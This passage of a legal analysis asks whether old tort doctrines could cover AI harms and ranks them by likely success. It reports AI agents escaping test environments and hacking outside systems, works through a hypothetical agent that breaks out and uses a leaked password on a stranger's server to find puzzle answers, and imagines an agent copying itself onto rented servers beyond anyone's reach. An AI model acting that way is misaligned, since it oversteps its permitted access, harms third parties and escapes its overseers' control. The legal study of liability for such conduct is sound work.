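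Six cases are too few to establish any of these patterns, and these six are well known because they produced large sums or striking rulings. Revivals that failed quietly are easy to miss. In *Donnelly v. Jenkins* (1880), which Dickinson mentions in a footnote, a man who had fallen into an elevator shaft asked a New York court to treat the elevator itself as a nuisance. The court refused, and the case is still little known.

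### Theories of how law absorbs technology

In *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (2018), Donald Gifford, the critic of product nuisance suits, also proposes a general explanation of why liability rules change. He argues that four factors matter when a new technology arrives: how often it injures people, how badly, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is to society. If claims are hard to prove, the law tends to drop the requirement of fault. If the technology is very useful, the law tends to keep or restore it. The number and severity of injuries can push the law in either direction, because they increase both the victims' need and the industry's liability costs.

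Gifford uses these factors to explain two opposite results. When railways and factory machines arrived in the nineteenth century, American judges gave most weight to their usefulness and moved from strict liability toward negligence. A few decades later, as more injured workers were unable to prove their employers' fault, legislatures adopted workers' compensation, which pays limited sums without proof of fault. Many employers supported it because they expected judges to abandon the rule that excused an employer when one worker's carelessness injured another, and because they preferred small fixed payments to jury awards.

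Gifford also describes a cycle much like those in the first table. In the 1960s and 1970s, most courts adopted strict liability for defective products. It lasted for manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that explodes, but by the end of the century courts had mostly returned to negligence for claims over designs and warnings. Gifford calls this "largely a faux revolution".

The history of flying fits Gifford's model well, since strict liability gave way to negligence as planes became safer and more useful. But two of the four factors can point in either direction, so the model can explain almost any result after the fact. Gifford himself says that weighing the factors is "inherently a political choice". He also limits the model to personal injuries, so it explains little about junk email, search rankings or recorded telephone calls.

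*History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, by Temple University law professor Gregory Mandel (2007), focuses more on how judges reason. It draws three lessons from past disputes: old legal categories may not suit a new technology, judges should not let awe of it cloud their judgment, and nobody can foresee what kinds of dispute it will cause. New York's 1873 boiler decision, which praised factories and railways, illustrates the second lesson well. California's pen register law illustrates the third, because the legislators of 2015 did not expect lawsuits over website trackers.

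*Guideline I* (2007) develops the lesson about categories with two early telegraph cases. In *Parks v. Alta California Telegraph Co.*, the court decided that a telegraph company was a common carrier, so it owed a customer for the loss caused by a garbled message. In *Breese v. U.S. Telegraph Co.*, the court decided it was not, so it owed no more than the price of the telegram. Both courts asked whether a telegraph company resembled a carrier of goods, but not why carriers had to pay for lost goods. One possible reason is that the law puts a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. A merchant could do little to protect a parcel on the road, but someone sending a telegram could pay to have it repeated back and check it for errors. If that was the reason, it didn't apply to telegraphs. In *Primrose*, the Supreme Court reached a result similar to the one in *Breese*.

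*Guideline I* raises the same objection about spam. If unwanted electronic signals are enough for a trespass, then junk mail, sales calls and television advertisements are trespasses too. The California Supreme Court had avoided that result in *Hamidi* by asking what the tort protects. Graham also warns that analogies based on similar form hold up poorly over time. Comparing the robot in the eBay case to an army of shoppers was one such analogy, and the judge who heard it was right to look at the load on the servers instead.

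### Whether the internet needed its own law

In the 1990s, Judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no such subject, just as there was no "law of the horse". Cases about horses involve sales, injuries and veterinary care, and he argued that a lawyer understands them better by learning contracts and torts than by collecting everything about horses. He advised lawyers to develop sound general rules and apply them to computer networks.

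Lessig (1999) answered in *The Law of the Horse* that the internet shows how law in general works alongside three other constraints on behavior: social norms, prices and what he calls architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the software. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because a child cannot easily look like an adult. The same ban does much less online, where the seller cannot see the buyer. Legislators can respond by changing the law or by requiring different software.

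The revivals give some support to both Easterbrook and Lessig. *Hamidi* is a good example of Easterbrook's advice, since the court refused to invent a rule for servers and asked whether the owner had lost anything, as it would have for a horse. Lessig's account better explains what happened to spam. Trespass injunctions and the CAN-SPAM Act both failed to control it, and filters then hid most of it. His account also explains why some of the more practical remedies in these cases changed a design. The second Sonning jury wanted passengers placed farther from the engine, and Judge Biedscheid made Meta turn off notifications at night.

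### Old law or new law

The title of Jack Balkin's *Law lives through categories; technology disrupts categories* (2013) sums up the critics' argument against old categories. Balkin, a law professor at Yale, points out that lawyers sort new things into old categories, and that a technology such as drones upsets the sorting. The opposite mistake is to treat every technology as unprecedented. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, describe looking for something "exceptional" in a technology as the conventional approach.

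Dickinson thinks the exceptional approach does more damage (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, January 2026). He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, fear it and then regulate it. The Catholic Church, for example, at first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later compiled an index of forbidden books. He argues that lawmakers can't know how a technology will develop, and that large companies are best placed to shape the rules and can best afford to comply with them. After Mississippi required social media sites to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

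Dickinson's alternative is general law, which can cover new facts without new categories. In 1983 a Georgia court held that a telephone directory company could be liable for libel after it printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear," although nobody had meant to write those words. Dickinson draws on such cases to argue that the same tort already covers false statements by chatbots.

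This argument does not depend on the revivals Dickinson would probably like least. Negligence, fraud and defamation are in daily use, whereas the deodand had nearly disappeared and trespass to chattels had fallen out of use. The low scores of most revivals are therefore consistent with his view, and suggest that plaintiffs do worse when they leave ordinary law for a doctrine that lets them avoid proving fault, loss or a contract. Mandel could agree with all of that. He and Dickinson differ mainly on legislation, where Dickinson's own example of the elevator somewhat weakens his position.

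Courts applied ordinary negligence to elevators, requiring reasonable care in building and maintaining them. Legislatures then passed much more specific laws. Some were silly, such as New York's ban on women operating elevators before seven in the morning, but others required automatic doors and safety clutches, and the court cases show why people wanted them. The man in *Donnelly* lost on negligence as well as nuisance, because nobody could show how the door to the shaft had come to be open. An automatic door could have prevented his fall. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. General law did adapt, as when Cardozo abandoned that rule in New York 21 years later in the Buick case, but people with good claims lost in the meantime.

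The deodand is stronger evidence against relying on judges. In *Baker v Bolton*, the common law itself denied families any claim for a death, until a statute changed the rule 38 years later. Other cases support Dickinson. The CAN-SPAM Act gave email users less protection than providers had been winning in court, and the wording of California's 1967 law became a trap for small businesses.

The scores fit Mandel's advice best. Strict liability did well where its reason still applied, because a blaster, like a reservoir owner, creates a danger that the neighbors cannot guard against. Trespass worked when a robot threatened to overload a server and failed when the complaint was about a message's content. Ohio relied on a resemblance between a search engine and a railway, and it won the least. The support for Mandel's advice is only modest, because the same facts determine both the scores and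 the judgment about whether the old reason applied.

The six cases do not consistently favor action by judges or by legislatures. Who could sue under the new statute mattered more. The 1846 Act gave the families of the dead a claim, and railway companies soon complained about the size of the awards. CAN-SPAM gave spam recipients no claim. California has now taken pen register claims over websites away from the people being tracked.

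## Which old doctrines are likely to reach AI harms

People who say a chatbot harmed them or their families mostly sue for negligence or under product liability law, and neither doctrine needs reviving. Plaintiffs are likely to want older doctrines mainly for harms that negligence and product liability do not cover.

### Suing chatbot companies under ordinary law

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the bot on its Character.AI service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed, including the claims for negligence and failure to warn. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she was not yet willing to treat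 the bot's words as protected speech. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, note that the parties have agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

To win on negligence, a family has to show that the company owed the user reasonable care, that it failed to provide it and that this failure caused the death. Causation is usually the hardest part. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the chain of causation unless the defendant had a special responsibility for the person, as a hospital or a jail does. Families now argue that the company could foresee the danger and that its chatbot took part in the suicide. ChatGPT allegedly sent Zane Shamblin, 23, an approving farewell when he wrote that it was time to end his life. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects negligence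 claims to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

A plaintiff in a product liability claim faults the product rather than the company's behavior. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI's usual answer is that ChatGPT is not a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, but the legal authority for this is thin. Ayanian cites a 1984 California ruling on whether the state could tax software that customers received on punch cards.

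The label may also matter less than the two sides suggest, because most courts now judge product designs and warnings much as they judge negligence. A jury would ask whether OpenAI could have used a safer design, such as one that ends a conversation about suicide and gives a crisis line number.

Much of the activity in 2026 has been new complaints and motions to dismiss. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The best guide to how a jury might react is still the social media verdict for K.G.M., in which California jurors found Meta and Google negligent.

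Another family is making a less familiar argument. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If a court agreed, it might compare ChatGPT's medical answers with those of a competent doctor.

False statements have been harder to sue over. ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, but it had invented the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The court relied on ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers and held that a reader could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact.

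### What ordinary law leaves out

Five kinds of harm fit these claims badly.

Publishers want a remedy for copying that copyright law allows, but American judges disagree about how much it allows. In 2025, one judge rejected a fair use defense from a legal research company that had copied a competitor's material, while two others accepted the defense for training language models on books. Where copyright doesn't protect them, publishers might turn to trespass to chattels or the old "hot news" doctrine, which covers the copying of fresh news.

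Public nuisance is the natural candidate for addressing harm spread so thinly across a population that no one person can prove a case, and common carriage is the candidate for addressing unequal access to AI models.

A model may also create a risk of catastrophe before it has injured anyone. Damages claims require an injury, so strict liability can deter the developer only through the threat of having to pay damages later. Public nuisance is the only old doctrine that lets a judge act before anyone is hurt, as judges did with gunpowder.

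The last gap concerns AI agents that do something nobody intended. To fill it, lawyers look to the law on employees, legal agents and animals.

Other AI harms have no obvious old doctrine to cover them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the harms of using AI into six categories, including disinformation and the economic effects of automation. A worker who loses a job to software has suffered no tort, because the common law has never protected people from more efficient competition.

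### Hot news

During the First World War, Britain and France barred the International News Service (INS) from their telegraph cables. INS then took war news from its rival, the Associated Press (AP), by copying public bulletin boards and early East Coast newspapers. It telegraphed the uncopyrighted stories to its customers, and some in the West could print them as early as AP's papers did. In *INS v. AP* (1918), the Supreme Court held that fresh news was "quasi property" between competitors, so INS could not take it while it still had commercial value. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that published knowledge is generally free for anyone to use and that any exception here should come from a legislature.

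The ruling rested on federal common law, most of which the Court abolished in 1938, but the doctrine, known as hot-news misappropriation, survives in a few states, chiefly New York. In 1997 the federal appeals court there narrowed it sharply when it ruled against the National Basketball Association in a case over a Motorola pager that showed scores during games. The court held that copyright law preempts the claim unless the plaintiff gathers time-sensitive information at a cost, a direct competitor free-rides on it, and such copying would threaten the plaintiff's incentive to keep gathering it. In 2011 the same court rejected a claim by Wall Street firms against a website that published their stock recommendations, because the site was reporting news that the firms themselves had made.

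The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for misappropriation as well as copyright infringement. A federal judge dismissed the misappropriation claim in April 2025 as preempted by copyright law. Training a model on years of old articles fits the doctrine poorly anyway, because little in an archive is still news. An AI search engine that summarizes a newspaper's scoop within minutes is much closer to INS. The publisher would still have to prove that such summaries threaten the reporting itself, and it would have to sue in one of the few states that recognize the claim.

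### Agency law and Mobley v. Workday

Under agency law, a person or company (the principal) answers for someone who acts on its behalf (the agent). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday, although it was not the employer for any of these jobs. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent. She relied on allegations that the employers had let Workday decide whom to reject, traditionally part of their own job, and that its software did more than apply their criteria mechanically. In May 2025 she let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

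The ruling fills a gap, since an applicant seldom knows why the software rejected them, and a single employer may not know either. But the agent in *Mobley* is a company, not its software. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which cannot be agents. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

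### Keeping a dangerous animal

In 1846, the year Parliament abolished the deodand, an English court decided *May v Burdett*, in which a monkey had bitten Sophia May. Lord Denman, the chief justice who had called deodands a check on reckless conduct, held that anyone who keeps an animal knowing it to be dangerous is liable for the injuries it causes, even without proof of carelessness. Later courts assumed that the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger knows the danger. The owner of a dog or a cow is strictly liable only after learning that the animal has a dangerous habit, although many US states now have stricter statutes on dog bites.

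The law on keepers of animals is a useful precedent for AI because an animal, like a model, acts on its own and cannot pay damages. Under the rule for domestic animals, judges would ask only what the developer knew about the particular model, so they would not have to decide whether AI in general is dangerous. But developers replace their models every few months. If GPT-5.4 has broken out of a test, a court would have to decide whether the developer therefore knew GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

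### An agent enters a stranger's server

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent overnight by asking it to solve a set of hacking puzzles. The agent escapes its test environment, finds a password that an employee of a restaurant supply company accidentally posted online, and uses it to search the company's server for answers. For the six hours this takes, customers cannot place orders. The company loses $40,000 and pays investigators $60,000. Nobody at the developer knows until morning.

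Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face after breaking out of a test environment with no direct human instruction (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests. Hugging Face's head said the company would not sue for now (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*). But a public interest law group sued OpenAI (Lotz, September 29, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group was not the victim of the hack, so it will probably have to justify its right to sue.

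The table gives the likely result for the supply company and for two variations. In one variation, the developer had already seen its agents break into other systems. In the other, the agent instead enters a clinic's network and disables equipment, which injures a patient.

| Claim | Supply company, no warning | Supply company, earlier break-ins | Injured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Fails, no intent | Possible | Fails, no intent |
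| Employer's liability, by analogy | Succeeds if a court accepts the analogy | Same | Same |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Fails, no physical harm | Same | Possible |
| Keeper of an animal, by analogy | Fails, first bite | Possible, though the loss is only money | Fails, first bite |
| Public nuisance | Fails, no public right | Same | Unlikely |
| Negligence | Probably fails, loss is only money | Same | Succeeds if the testing was careless |

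Six hours without orders is the kind of harm that *Hamidi* requires for trespass, but intent is missing. A trespasser must mean to make contact with the property, though not to cause harm, and nobody at the developer chose this server. Courts also treat a result as intended if the person was substantially certain it would follow. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the law group accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were running amok, which matters under that rule. Even then, knowing that some agent will probably break into some server is a weaker basis for intent than knowing that a particular agent will break into a particular server.

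The federal computer fraud statute has the same problem, because it prohibits intentional access. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in a British act of 1990. The old rule about a person who orders a dog to attack does not help either. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that this rule depends on the owner's intent, and OpenAI had none.

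Employer liability would solve this problem. If a human employee had broken into the server to finish an assigned task, the employer would have to pay, however carefully it had supervised the employee. A court that treated the agent the same way could count the agent's purpose as the missing intent, and the supply company would recover its $40,000. It might not recover the $60,000, since the *Hamidi* majority refused to count money spent responding to an intrusion. But the court would have to treat software as an employee, which the Restatement rejects. Rhode Island's strict liability bill would reach roughly the same result by statute.

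The other strict liability rules mainly cover injuries to people and physical property. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* argues for using the rule on dangerous activities after the Hugging Face hack, but that rule might not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses were probably financial. Public nuisance protects rights that the public shares, so it would not cover a hack of a private company's server.

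The supply company could probably prove carelessness, as a negligence claim requires. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who says a court can infer fault without understanding the system, as it can when a self-driving car runs a red light. But courts usually refuse negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money. In 2019 California's highest court applied that rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes in Los Angeles. Negligence is the doctrine that courts accept most readily, but the supply company would recover nothing under it without the wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes.

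### Where federal preemption stands

Congress has not preempted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation impliedly preempts conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

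Whether federal preemption would block negligence suits depends on the wording. The legislative framework the White House published in March asks Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and shield developers from lawsuits, which could end many of the claims in this field (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). A ban on states "regulating" AI could have the same effect less explicitly. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document opposing one such provision, it would block wrongful death suits because the Supreme Court counts common-law claims as regulation. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that combined a federal duty of care with preemption of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

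The main House bill is narrower. The *FRONTIER Act* text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce laws protecting minors and generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois as examples of the laws the clause targets.

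The bill does not mention common law, but it covers any "order, or other requirement". In a 2008 case about a heart catheter, the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a medical device statute included tort duties. A suit over a suicide involving a chatbot should still survive, because negligence applies to everybody and the claim has little to do with the three areas. Florida's request that OpenAI stop building models without independent guardrails is more vulnerable to preemption, because an order granting it would impose outside checks on one AI developer. Florida could reply that nuisance is also generally applicable law.

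The federal government would license auditors to assess the largest developers. Nobody could sue a licensed auditor, including under common law, over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The bill would also address catastrophic risk more directly than nuisance law can before an injury occurs. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

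On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. Her office had not released the full text by late November. Democrats take control of the House in January. The revision would probably protect common-law claims better than the July version, though courts would have to decide whether a jury's verdict counts as more protective.

### How the doctrines rank

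The second column below estimates the chance that an American appeals court will uphold a claim of this kind against an AI company by the end of 2030. The third rates, out of 10, how much good the doctrine would do if courts generally accepted it. The ranking is by the product of the two. These are rough judgments based on the earlier revivals and the rulings so far.

| Doctrine | Chance | Good | Result | Event that would change the ranking |
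|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 95% | 9 | 8.6 | Congress shields developers from state lawsuits |
| Product liability | 85% | 8 | 6.8 | State high courts hold that a chatbot is a service |
| Agency, for companies that make decisions for others | 75% | 6 | 4.5 | An appeals court rejects the theory in *Mobley* |
| California wiretapping law | 70% | 4 | 2.8 | The legislature limits sections 631 and 632 too |
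| Employer's liability for AI agents | 30% | 8 | 2.4 | A state enacts a bill like Rhode Island's |
| Public nuisance | 40% | 5 | 2.0 | New Mexico's appeals courts rule on Meta |
| Trespass to chattels | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | A court accepts lost readers as harm |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | 15% | 6 | 0.9 | An escaped model injures people despite careful testing |
| Keeper of an animal | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | A developer keeps using an agent after a break-in |
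| Hot-news misappropriation | 10% | 4 | 0.4 | A publisher proves that AI summaries closed a newsroom |
| Common carriage without a statute | 5% | 4 | 0.2 | One provider gains a near monopoly on capable models |

Strict liability for dangerous activities was the most successful of the six revivals, but it ranks eighth here because most AI suits so far allege that a company skipped precautions. It might cover large harms, but it scores only 6 for usefulness because a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer.

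A trespass claim has a fair chance in court but scores low for usefulness, because a winning publisher would get relief only from the load on its server.

Public nuisance could bring in more money than anything else in the table, but it scores 5 because the money tends to arrive years late and weak claims can also produce settlements. Florida's case could raise or lower that score, but a ruling on ChatGPT's conversations would have little bearing on models that break into computers.

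The employer analogy is the most valuable of the doctrines that courts have yet to accept. Liability would not depend on what the developer intended or how carefully it tested, and businesses already understand the rule from employing staff. Judges may be reluctant to adopt it because it would also make a small shop liable for an agent it had rented and could not inspect. When one company lends a worker to another, courts already decide who pays mainly by asking which company controlled the work, and they could ask the same about a developer and its customer.

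None of these claims works against an agent that has no owner. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) raises this problem in proposing a credit system for AI. If an agent copied itself onto rented servers and paid the bills in cryptocurrency, there would be nobody to sue. The government could still bring a forfeiture case against the servers and the money, as it does against a smuggler's boat when the smuggler has fled. Existing forfeiture statutes would allow this only if the property was linked to certain crimes, and a prosecutor would have to show that a crime can occur when no person intended one.
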